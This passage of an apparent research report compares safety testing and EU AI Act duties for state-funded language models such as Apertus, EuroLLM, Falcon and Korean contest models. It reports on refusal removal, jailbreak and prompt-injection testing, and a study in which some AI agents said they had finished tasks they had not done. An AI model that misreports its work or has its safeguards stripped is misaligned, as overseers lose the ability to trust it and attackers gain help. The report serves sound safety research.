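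The researchers then took versions of both models whose refusals someone had removed, and retrained them to refuse. With English examples alone, the 70B model complied with 0.05% of harmful requests in English and 19.8% in Slovenian. With examples from all 12 languages, the Slovenian figure fell to 1.5%. For the 8B model, English examples alone cut the Slovenian figure to 2.1%. Whether refusals carry over to small languages therefore depends on the model, and a developer has to test each one. Krasnodębska and colleagues did not test any state-funded model, but their 1,400 test requests per language are public, and anyone could run them on EuroLLM.

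Their results are also relevant to how the Apertus team tested for dangerous abilities. With its refusals removed, the smaller Llama complied with 74.7% of harmful requests in English but only 49.7% in French and 26.2% in German. Either the removal works less well outside English or the model gives worse harmful answers in other languages. If the removal is incomplete, testers who use such a model in German or French will underestimate what an attacker could get from it.

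### How much depends on the judge

An attack success rate depends on the judge that decides what counts as a success. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight automatic judges with one researcher's hand labels on the same 1,040 answers from two older Llama models. The human labels put the attack success rate at 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other, while the judges' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The HarmBench classifier missed 21 of the 48 answers that the researcher considered harmful and wrongly counted 6 others. It and OpenAI's moderation tool ranked the two models' vulnerability in opposite order, though the human labels showed little difference between them. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that one person's labels are also an imperfect standard.

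Llama Guard 3 erred in the opposite direction, missing 3 harmful answers and wrongly counting 20 harmless ones as harmful. TII used it to judge Falcon-H1R, so Falcon's 98% safe answers can't be compared directly with the HarmBench scores for Apertus, which come from different prompts and a judge that makes different errors.

The choice of requests matters as much. The 8B Apertus 1.0 complied with 16.2% of plain requests in its own team's tests. Neuwinger and colleagues measured 8.5% on plain English requests, but they used a different judge and left out HarmBench's copyright category and the requests that depend on extra context. They also found that testing only one wording of each request misses about half of the requests that would succeed with some other wording.

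Fixed tests have a deeper limit, which Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, found across 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 81% cover only risks that their makers had defined in advance, and 79% reduce safety to a pass rate, so that a rude joke and a working bomb recipe can count as one failure each. Yu and colleagues suggest weighting each failure rate by how often people make such requests:

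calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests.

In one example, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones. Self-harm made up 0.05% of requests in a collection of real conversations and hate 0.14%, so the model would be expected to answer about 1 self-harm request and 7 hateful ones in every 100,000 requests. The refusal rates differ by less than three points, but the expected rates differ sixfold, partly because hateful requests are more common. This calculation depends on how often people make each kind of request. A company that runs its own model can count requests in its logs, but the developers of an open model can only guess.

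### Scores with guardrails added

LatticeFlow AI, which sells evaluation services to businesses adopting AI, published a security test of Apertus on the day the model came out. *Is Swiss LLM Ready for Enterprise Adoption?* reports that Apertus rejected up to 21.2% of attacks without guardrails, which it calls typical of open models, and up to 99% with them. It also reports 98.4% service quality for ordinary users with the guardrails in place. The article ends by inviting companies that plan to adopt the model to get in touch, so LatticeFlow benefits if readers conclude that Apertus is risky alone and safe with expert help.

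The first figure implies an attack success rate of at least 78.8%, more than twice the HarmBench rate for either Apertus model. LatticeFlow's attacks were probably harder to resist than HarmBench's. They included jailbreaks and prompt injections, which try to override a system's instructions. The 99% is the best result from about a dozen guardrails, and the company does not say which one achieved it. If it chose the best guardrail using the same attacks it reported results on, that guardrail would probably score lower on new attacks.

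The general finding is still credible, because guardrails also helped in another developer's test. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* reports a 93.00% pass rate on HarmBench for its reasoning model with safety instructions, and 98.25% when Llama Guard 3 also checks the conversation. For someone using Apertus through a website, the host's choice of guardrail could therefore matter more than most differences between models. LatticeFlow gives no results by language, so a host serving Romansh or Serbian speakers cannot assume that the 99% applies to them.

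## What does the law require of these models?

Of the laws that apply to the four national projects, only the EU's AI Act has detailed rules for foundation models. Every developer it covers must respect copyright and publish a summary of its training data, but only developers of very large models must test them for severe risks. None of the four projects is known to have trained a model that large.

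### Who has to comply

The Act covers any "provider" that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider can be a company or a public authority. Uploading a model to a public download site counts as placing it on the market, even if the model is free. TII and the Swiss universities therefore start with the same duties as Google.

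A public developer has one possible way to avoid these requirements. The Act defines supplying a model as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", and a university could argue that a free research release is not commercial. The Swiss team has not relied on this argument. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) names the institute as the provider of Apertus 1.5 and gives 14 July 2026 as the date the model was placed on the EU market.

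EuroLLM's provider is harder to identify because the model has no parent institution. When a consortium releases a model, the Commission usually regards the coordinator as the provider, but it decides case by case.

### The basic duties and the relief for open models

The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, gives providers four main duties:

1. Keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, and show it to regulators on request.
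2. Give companies that build on the model the information they need about its abilities and limits.
3. Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs from text and data mining.
4. Publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, using an official template.

A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties and from appointing a representative, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary.

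The relief depends on the licence. EuroLLM's plain Apache 2.0 licence should qualify. TII's licence for Falcon 180B would not, because companies needed separate permission to host the model. The Falcon 3 terms are doubtful too. The Commission accepts restrictions on use that reasonably address a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights, but TII's ban on disparaging other people goes well beyond that.

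Apertus 1.5 might not qualify for the relief, because its team collects contact details. The Commission treats a demand for personal data in exchange for access as payment unless the provider uses the data only to keep the model secure. The Apertus team uses the details to send updates, and perhaps only some of those count as security. Without the relief, the team's published documentation would probably cover most of the first two duties. The team would also need an EU representative, but the institute left the line for one blank in its summary.

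### The research exemption

The Act does not apply to models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 25*, this exemption is meant to respect the freedom of science, and research on other models is also exempt until they are placed on the market.

Most national models do not qualify for this exemption because research is not their "sole" purpose. Swisscom offers Apertus to business customers, and the EuroLLM licence allows commercial use. GPT-SW3's restricted release came closest to pure research, but its testers included companies, and it predated the Act.

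### How large the models are in legal terms

The Act measures a model's scale by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in its training. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. This gives the usual estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

For the first 70B Apertus, the formula gives 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report a slightly higher 6.74 × 10²⁴, probably because the formula leaves out the computation needed to compare each token with earlier ones.

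The Commission generally considers a language model to be general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could do serious harm across the EU. The table applies the short formula to the national models and two of Meta's.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Share of the 10²⁵ threshold |
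|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-SW3 40B | 40 billion | 0.32 trillion | 7.7 × 10²² | 0.8% |
| Falcon 40B | 40 billion | 1 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ | 2% |
| EuroLLM-22B | 22.6 billion | 4 trillion | 5.4 × 10²³ | 5% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 8 billion | 19 trillion | 9.1 × 10²³ | 9% |
| Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 38% |
| Apertus 1.0 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 63% |
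| Apertus 1.5 70B | 70 billion | 17 trillion | 7.1 × 10²⁴ | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 379% |

GPT-SW3 falls below the lower threshold, so the duties for general-purpose models probably do not apply to it. The threshold is only indicative, and the Commission could include a smaller model that was unusually versatile, but GPT-SW3 is an unlikely candidate.

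Apertus could cross the upper threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP through further training, even if the model gets no larger. The Commission counts later training by the same provider as part of the same model, so the tokens added for version 1.5 count toward the total along with the original 15 trillion. At the rate Hernández-Cano and colleagues report, the 70B model would reach the threshold after about 22 trillion tokens. It has already been trained on 17 trillion, so three more extensions the size of the last one would be enough to cross it.

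### What changes above the threshold

A provider that expects to cross the threshold has to notify the Commission within two weeks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the duties that follow. The provider must:

- evaluate the model by standard methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator;
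- protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and attack.

Releasing a model openly does not exempt its developer from any of these duties. None of them legally applies to the four national developers, so the Apertus team's tests on weapons and cyberattacks were voluntary. The duties do apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for their most advanced models. They also apply to Meta for Llama 3.1 405B, which came out in 2024, but Meta has until August 2027 to comply.

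The threshold separates large models from smaller ones, regardless of who funded them. Llama 3.3 70B took about as much computation to train as the first Apertus and is also below the threshold. Google's Gemma 4 31B would have to be trained on about 54 trillion tokens to reach it. The developers of most commercial models that researchers compare with Apertus therefore have no more legal duty to test for severe risks than Apertus's developers do.

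If a future Apertus crossed the 10²⁵ threshold, the team could argue that it still lacks the abilities of the most advanced models. The European Commission accepts benchmark scores as evidence, and Apertus's current scores would be strong evidence. The Commission does not accept the argument that safeguards have removed the risk. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if the model's abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The Commission says it is reviewing the threshold.

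The rules are weakest for modified models. Someone who changes another developer's model normally becomes a provider only after using more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that compute, so a person who does it and publishes the result takes on no duties as a provider.

### Deadlines and enforcement

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, ask for its withdrawal and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A €15 million fine would equal most of the ETH Board's four-year grant to the Swiss institute.

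The Digital Omnibus, an EU law that amended the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, days before enforcement began. It did not change the duties in Article 53, and the 10²⁵ threshold is also unchanged in the European Commission's *Article 51*. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) explains that the law gave the AI Office sole oversight of AI systems built by the underlying model's developer or by another member of the same group. If AI71 offered a Falcon chatbot in the EU, this rule might apply, since the same Abu Dhabi council oversees AI71 and TII.

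Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that reached the market before 2 August 2025, which include the older Falcon and EuroLLM models. TII could argue that the later deadline also covers Falcon-H1R, released in January 2026, because TII built it on a model from May 2025 and the Commission treats a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model. The EuroLLM team could make a similar argument for EuroLLM-22B if its preview came out before 2 August 2025. Apertus was first released a month after that date, so its developers had to comply immediately.

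### Who has published a training-data summary

The Swiss institute has published summaries for both generations of Apertus. By December 2026, *GPAI Training Transparency*, a list kept by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, included 80 summaries and 46 models that seem to need one but have none. EuroLLM and Falcon appear in neither group, and neither team is known to have published a summary. The EuroLLM team has released much of its training data, which is more useful to researchers than a summary but does not replace the official form.

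The lab grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness to people such as copyright holders.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Apertus 1.5 | Swiss AI Initiative | B+ | A+ |
| PLLuM 12B | Polish digital ministry | B+ | C+ |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Gemma 4 | Google | C+ | C |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | C | C |
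| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

The lab had given Apertus 1.5 lower grades in August, noting that the institute reported using web crawlers but gave no details about them. The top grades went to Pleias, a French company that trains on openly licensed data, so a private developer can do as well as a public one.

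The threat of enforcement seems to have prompted more providers to publish summaries. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found early in the year that none of the major providers had published one. Days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab, in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), criticised providers for using vague wording such as "may use" and for not listing the websites they had crawled. The lab says the AI Office is now investigating compliance with this duty, but no fine is publicly known.

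### Who signed the code of practice

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Providers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, while others have to justify their own methods and may receive more requests for information. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

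None of the four national developers was among the first signatories of the EU code, and in July 2026 the Swiss institute still answered "No" to the summary template's question about whether it had signed. The institute has published its own "Code of Practice", which describes how Apertus meets the Act's requirements. The title could mislead readers into thinking that the institute had signed the EU code. Any provider may also adopt the EU code's safety chapter voluntarily. Doing so would commit the Apertus team to the kind of risk assessment that the law requires only above the threshold.

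### Apertus's claims of compliance

The Apertus team and its partners have made claims of varying strength about the model's legal compliance. At the launch in September 2025, Swisscom (2025) said the developers had given "due consideration" to Swiss law and the AI Act's transparency rules. swiss.tech's *Switzerland launches its first open and transparent AI model* reported the developers' stronger claim that Apertus was the first major model to comply with those rules. In slides from May 2026, Schlag (2026) gave Apertus a tick for compliance with Article 53 of the Act and gave crosses to Qwen, DeepSeek, Mistral, Llama and OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 models.

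In June 2026, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*, the front page of the project's website, had the heading "Compliant at Scale" and described Apertus as "built to meet EU AI Act requirements". By November, the heading on the Swiss AI Initiative's *Open weights, open data, open science* was "Responsible at Scale", and the text below the heading no longer mentioned the Act. Neither page gives a reason for the change. The model card for Apertus 1.5 still links to the AI Act documents.

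No regulator is known to have confirmed or rejected the claim of compliance. The claim is well supported for the first release, which has a published copyright policy, a highly graded summary and far more documentation than the Act requires of an open model. Schlag's crosses were at least partly fair in May, when many large companies had not published a summary, but OpenAI, Mistral, Meta and DeepSeek have all published at least one since.

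The data for version 1.5 runs to April 2026, but the team reused its list of website opt-outs from January 2025. If a publisher began blocking AI crawlers in those 15 months, its older pages could still be in the data. For two image collections, the team removed only material from websites on the opt-out list.

The licences of the new speech data are also uncertain. GigaSpeech has an Apache licence but contains audio from podcasts and YouTube, and the people who assembled it may not have owned the recordings. The institute's policy excludes share-alike licences, yet its summary lists one for part of People's Speech. The institute specifies that it used only the permitted parts of two other mixed collections, but it does not say this about People's Speech. These may be drafting errors, and they concern copyright rather than dangerous abilities. Still, they show why a claim about version 1.0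 does not automatically carry over to a later version.

### What national law adds

The EU's 2019 copyright directive treats public research more generously than commercial work. It lets research organisations copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and copyright owners cannot opt out. Companies rely on a separate exception that lets owners opt out. A university might therefore argue that it could train on websites that block AI crawlers, though the argument weakens once companies use the model. The Apertus team respected opt-outs anyway.

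Switzerland is outside the EU and has no general AI law. Its copyright act has had a similar research exception since 2020. Its data protection act applies to AI, and the two universities, as federal bodies, generally need a legal basis to process personal data. In February 2025 the Federal Council decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and to prepare draft legislation for consultation by the end of 2026. For now, Swiss law does not require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities before publishing it.

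Swedish law adds little to the EU AI Act, which applies directly in Sweden. Only the European Commission can enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Swedish data protection authority could act if GPT-SW3 exposed personal details, but it has no power to review what else the model can do.

The UAE is not known to have a binding law on foundation models. Its 2024 charter on AI lists principles such as safety and human oversight but sets no penalties. The federal data protection law of 2021 exempts government bodies, so it probably does not cover TII, although it would cover many private companies doing the same work. The strictest legal requirements on Falcon therefore come from the EU, and they apply only because TII offers the model there.

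## Do other national programmes work the same way?

Other national programmes mostly work the same way. In South Korea, Singapore, Japan and Saudi Arabia, no independent body is known to approve state-funded models on safety grounds, and no developer is known to have withheld or delayed one over safety concerns. But the Korean, Singaporean and Japanese programmes have done more than most of the four main projects to build safety tests in their own languages. South Korea also has a state safety institute that has tested its national models.

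| Programme | Who pays | Who develops the models | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project | The science ministry | Competing teams led by companies | Open weights for LG's model, under Apache 2.0 |
| Singapore's SEA-LION | The government, through the national programme AI Singapore | AI Singapore | Open weights |
| Japan's LLM-jp | Mainly the education ministry | Universities and companies, led by the National Institute of Informatics | Fully open |
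| Saudi Arabia's ALLaM | The government | The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) | Weights of a 7B model; a 34B model through a chat service |

The other European programmes vary less in how they work. Like EuroLLM, Spain's Salamandra, Italy's Minerva and Germany's Teuken come from publicly funded research projects that trained on public supercomputers and released the weights. Their HarmBench results range from fairly good to the worst among the state-funded models.

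### South Korea's contest

The South Korean government runs its programme as a knockout contest. According to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026), the programme began in June 2025 and aims to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and Upstage each led a team in the first round. The government set aside about 200 billion won ($136 million) for them (The Korea Times, 2025).

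This goal makes safety harder because the Apertus team's main safeguard against malicious use is its model's limited ability, and the Korean government is paying to remove that kind of limit. One of the competing models, Motif 3, ranked tenth in the world in August 2026 on an index of general ability run by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

The contest gives safety little weight. In the second round, each team could earn 25 points from the Artificial Analysis index, 15 from a government agency's own benchmark, 35 from experts and 25 from users. *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)* (Seo Hyo-bin, 2026) lists the index's nine tests. They cover office work, banking tasks, coding, science, long documents and factual accuracy, but none measures whether a model refuses a harmful request.

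The experts could consider safety, and the ministry rated LG's model highly for reliability and risk management (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). But the best and worst expert scores were only 2.4 points apart, compared with 4 points for the benchmark scores and 5 for the user scores, so differences in safety could have little effect on the result.

The ministry is willing to put other criteria ahead of capability. It dropped Motif, which scored 47 on the index, and kept LG, which scored 31, saying that Motif did less well on usability and practical application. In the first round it disqualified Naver Cloud for not meeting the project's requirement for original technology, as The Korea Times reported in *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). Some teams had been accused of plagiarising code and components from other models.

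The originality rule is the clearest example in these programmes of a funding condition that developers must meet however well they score. The government could write a similar rule for safety, such as a maximum success rate for attacks in Korean. As of August, the ministry had not decided how to score the third round.

A safety rule would also have to apply earlier than the contest's evaluations do now. LG AI Research published the weights of its 750-billion-parameter model, K-EXAONE 2.0, on 31 July 2026. The ministry announced the second-round results on 18 August, and by then people had been able to download the model for more than two weeks.

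*Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the South Korean government expects to choose two finalists in February 2027 and to begin a separate frontier programme in March with 4.7 trillion won. That is more than 20 times the support announced for the original teams.

The government has also chosen a consortium led by Naver Cloud to build a foundation model for cybersecurity, according to The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026). A model that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. The argument that a weak model is safe to publish would not apply to this model, because the government is funding it for its hacking skill.

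### A safety institute without a veto

South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024. The country's AI Basic Act, in effect since January 2026, provides for the institute, according to *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* (2026). The institute concentrates on severe risks. Its *AI Safety Assessment* gives examples such as models that could help someone obtain chemical or biological weapons, or that could escape human oversight.

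In an interview, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (Kim Dong-won, 2026), Kim Myung-joo, the director of South Korea's AI Safety Institute, said that the institute had carried out safety evaluations for the national project. He said that it cannot approve or stop a release. It supplies evidence, and the company and the government decide whether to launch a model or restrict some of its functions. He added that the institute has no guaranteed access to new models, and that companies do not invite it in simply because it wants to run a test.

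The institute tested 42 Korean and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026 but published only the models' names and the subjects of the tests, as Lee Na-yeon (2026) reports in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*. People in the industry suspect that it did not want to expose the gap between foreign models and those in the national project.

The main exception was Kanana, a model from the internet company Kakao, which did not lead a team in the contest. The science ministry announced that Kanana had outscored Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3 on several safety benchmarks, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). Both models were more than a year old by then, so they were easy to beat.

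In June 2026 the director promised to publish as much as possible unless a developer refused, although the institute may still hide some models' names. Its first detailed report, written with Singapore's safety institute, tested whether AI agents leak sensitive data while following ordinary instructions. Agents that did their tasks well often handled data badly, and some said they had finished a task when they had not run the tool it required. But the report identifies the models only as A, B and C, so a public office cannot use it to choose between them.

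The safety institute also has an independence problem. It belongs to ETRI, a state research institute under the science ministry. ETRI competed in the first round as a member of NC AI's team, while the ministry chose the winners. NC AI's elimination in January 2026 removed the direct conflict. There is no sign that the conflict distorted any test, but outsiders could check this only if the institute published the results.

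Other countries' institutes have concentrated on commercial models. According to mt.co.kr (2026), a Korean news site, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before launch. The British institute tested an OpenAI model before its release on a simulated company network with 32 stages. The site also describes a proposal to give government evaluators access to the most powerful closed models for up to 30 days before release. The proposal excludes open-weight models.

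Such a rule would exclude nearly all the national models. Its supporters could argue that anyone can test an open model after release, but this is a weak argument because the developer cannot recall the weights if the results are bad. They could also argue that a small institute should spend its time on the most capable systems. That argument is stronger for a model like Apertus, but it would not justify skipping the Korean models if they came close to the government's 95% target.

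### Safety tests in local languages

The Japanese project, LLM-jp, built its own safety dataset because in 2024 there was no Japanese one for training a model to answer safely or for testing whether it did. Most national programmes face a similar gap. *LLM-jp* (2024) describes how project members and paid annotators wrote questions that need careful answers, together with good replies. The first version had 945 examples, of which the team used 762 to fine-tune its second model and kept 183 for testing.

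In the early test, three people rated the model's answers to only 61 questions on a five-point scale. If they had judged half of the answers unsafe, the true rate could have been between about 38% and 63%.

The dataset later grew to 1,800 examples. *AnswerCarefully* (Suzuki, Katsumata and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning on it made a Japanese model's answers safer without making its ordinary answers less useful. The team also used it to compare 12 Japanese models and added English translations so that other countries could adapt it. The dataset is about 0.04% of the size of the instruction data for the first Apertus, so any of the four main teams has the resources to write one.

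Singapore's programme covers more languages. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) describes a benchmark in seven Southeast Asian languages, with an English version of each example. Native speakers wrote or checked the material, which includes subjects that are sensitive only in a particular country. Developers of multilingual safety tests often translate English tests instead. An earlier test for the region, SEALS, relied on Google Translate without human checking.

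A group that includes AI Singapore researchers has also built guardrails for the region. None of the four main developers is known to offer anything similar. *SEA-Guard* (2026) compares the Singapore group's guardrails with filters from Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Singapore's approach would suit Switzerland, because one public team could build a Romansh or Serbian filter once for every host of Apertus to use.

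In Korea, *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026) presents safety as one of eight headline measures, alongside mathematics and coding, and measures it with a Korean benchmark called KGC-Safety. The scores below, where higher is better, come from Wizwand's *Safety Evaluation on KGC-SAFETY (test)*, a page that collects benchmark results.

| Model | Universal values | Social safety | Korean sensitivity | Future risk | Total |
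|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE (LG) | 97.5 | 96.9 | 94.3 | 95.0 | 96.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B (OpenAI) | 94.6 | 96.9 | 86.3 | 90.3 | 92.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 76.0 | 77.5 | 71.0 | 62.5 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3 235B (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.1 | 63.5 | 54.7 | 66.2 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B (LG) | 63.6 | 57.2 | 60.7 | 46.7 | 58.0 |

LG's lead over OpenAI's model is largest on Korean sensitivity, at 8 points, and the two models tie on social safety. This pattern would be expected if local testing catches problems that general safety training misses. But LG's previous model came last in every category, including Korean sensitivity, so having a Korean developer does not guarantee that a model is safe for Koreans. LG chose the test for its own report and may have trained the new model with the same categories in mind. The safety institute could settle the matter by publishing its own results for K-EXAONE.

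LG also has its own review process, which has assessed the ethical impact of all its research projects since 2024, before the national contest began. In 2025 it reviewed about 60 projects and identified 219 possible risks, according to LG AI Research's *Proving Safety, Ensuring Trust*. The number of risks shows little about how serious they were or whether LG dropped a project because of them.

Arabic has fewer resources of this kind. *SalamahBench* (2026) finds that developers of Arabic models mostly copy the safety training used for English ones. *Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS* (2026) describes a set of 801 human-written Arabic prompts covering eight kinds of attack. The best of the seven models tested gave safe answers only 68% of the time. ALLaM's low attack success rate on HarmBench, which is in English, is therefore weak evidence that it would be safe for a Saudi ministry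 whose users write in Arabic.

### Is a homegrown model a better fit?

Governments often justify national models by saying they will understand local culture better. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*. They gave ten models multiple-choice questions in six languages, drawn from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 87.6% of the Korean questions correctly, while HyperClovaX, from the Korean company Naver, answered 71.7%. In Thai, GPT-4o scored 72.7% and the Thai model Typhoon about 46%. In Chinese, however, Alibaba's larger Qwen2 model scored higher than its foreign rivals.

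Chae and colleagues also tried to jailbreak the models, and concluded that developers of national models had often missed even basic safety standards. They suspect that the emphasis on culture led developers to neglect safety. They found no documented safety measures for Typhoon or for Nordic-Llama3, which AI Sweden built after GPT-SW3 using Meta's Llama 3. Where developers had described safety work, it was unclear whether they repeated it for later versions.

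The study defines national models broadly, including those from private companies such as Mistral and Alibaba. The models date from 2024 or earlier, before LG's large improvement on KGC-Safety. The study is good evidence that being national did not by itself make models safe, but poor evidence about the Korean and Singaporean models of 2026.

### Building on another developer's model

A country can avoid most of the computing needed to train a national model by adapting an existing one. AI Singapore built the latest SEA-LION models, with 30 billion and 120 billion parameters, on Nvidia's Nemotron 3. The training times and processor counts in *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) come to a total of about 13,000 GPU hours for both models, including post-training. The Swiss team planned to use about three million GPU hours for the first Apertus.

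Adapting an existing model is attractive because it can improve performance in regional languages. On AI Singapore's regional test suite, the 120B model scored 63.4, compared with 49.3 for the Nvidia model it came from. Its score for following instructions in Burmese rose from 18.0 to 61.7. A model that follows Burmese instructions better will also follow harmful instructions in Burmese better unless it has learned to refuse them in that language.

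AI Singapore relies on Nvidia for much of SEA-LION's safety. It could not filter the original pretraining data, because Nvidia had already trained the base models. In post-training, the team trained SEA-LION towards the tokens that a larger Nvidia model rated more likely at each step, then merged the result with Nvidia's finished models. SEA-LION probably acquired refusals from Nvidia's models in these two steps. But further training can weaken refusals even when the new data is harmless, so the adapted model needs fresh tests.

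AI Singapore has added SEA-SafeguardBench to its regular test suite, which runs every model eight times to allow for random variation. The testing is careful, but SEA-SafeguardBench, like ToxiGen, measures whether a model recognises unsafe text. A compliance test in the same seven languages would also measure whether the model goes along with unsafe requests.

### A national model behind a chat service

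Saudi Arabia's ALLaM has the closest ties to a government of the four. SDAIA, the state authority that created it, gathered the training data with more than 400 experts and 160 government organisations, according to *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025). SDAIA built some versions on Meta's Llama 2 and trained others from scratch. It also enforces the kingdom's data protection law, so it both develops the model and supervises the model's use of personal data.

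*ALLaM* (2024) gives users advice similar to that in the four main cases. It reports "comprehensive safety training" but warns that the model may still produce toxic answers, and it leaves thorough safety evaluation to developers who build on the model. It also says that the model's output should not be treated as a statement by its creators, a useful warning for a government-made model.

HUMAIN, a state-owned company, runs the larger 34B model as a closed chat service, and so keeps the control that the four main developers gave up by publishing weights. But this also means that outsiders cannot test the model with its refusals removed.

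Nacar (2025), in *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*, tested the service through its website, entering 23 prompts five times each. Three American models graded the 115 answers, and Nacar judged ALLaM robust and ready for practical use. The prompts covered dialects, arithmetic, reasoning and creative writing as well as safety, so only a few can have been hostile. A tester using the website also cannot tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter that HUMAIN has added.

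### Practices compared

In the table, "not done" means that public statements or the programme's design rule out the practice. "Not disclosed" means that no known public record shows whether the programme follows it.

| Practice | South Korea | Singapore | Japan | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer controls the pretraining data | Done; the contest requires original models | Not done; Nvidia trained the base models | Done | Done for some models; others started from Llama 2 |
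| Safety tests in local languages | Done, by LG and the safety institute | Done, in seven languages | Done | Outside groups have built Arabic tests |
| Tests by a state safety institute | Done; results for the contest's models not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Safety pass mark as a funding condition | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Release held until state evaluation ended | Not done for K-EXAONE 2.0 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
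| Developer or host can correct the model for all users | Not done for K-EXAONE 2.0; weights are public | Not done; weights are public | Not done; weights are public | Done for the 34B chat service |

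## Did public funding cause the differences from commercial labs?

Public funding probably explains some of the differences between national and commercial developers, but not the ones that matter most for severe harm. Publicly funded universities tend to publish more about their training data than companies do, and the Apertus team went further than any known company in respecting opt-outs. Testing for severe misuse depends more on how capable a developer's models are than on who funds them. Open release also explains some differences in monitoring, because no developer can watch how people use a model on their own machines.

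### The case for public ownership

Advocates of "public AI" want governments to fund, build and run models much as they run libraries or water systems. The Public AI Network (2024), a group of researchers and campaigners, makes the most direct safety argument for this. It claims that private companies are racing one another "while cutting corners". It argues that public builders can develop "high standards for safe and responsible design" because they have duties to the public. It says companies could then adopt these standards, or governments could make them compulsory.

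Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders blame the profit motive for AI's harms, such as job cuts, creative work taken without permission and heavy energy use. In *Rewiring Democracy Now* (2026), they describe these harms as "business strategies, and problems generated by capitalism". They argue that a public developer could train on licensed data with renewable power and stop at a useful size instead of chasing benchmark scores. They call Apertus the most advanced public model so far.

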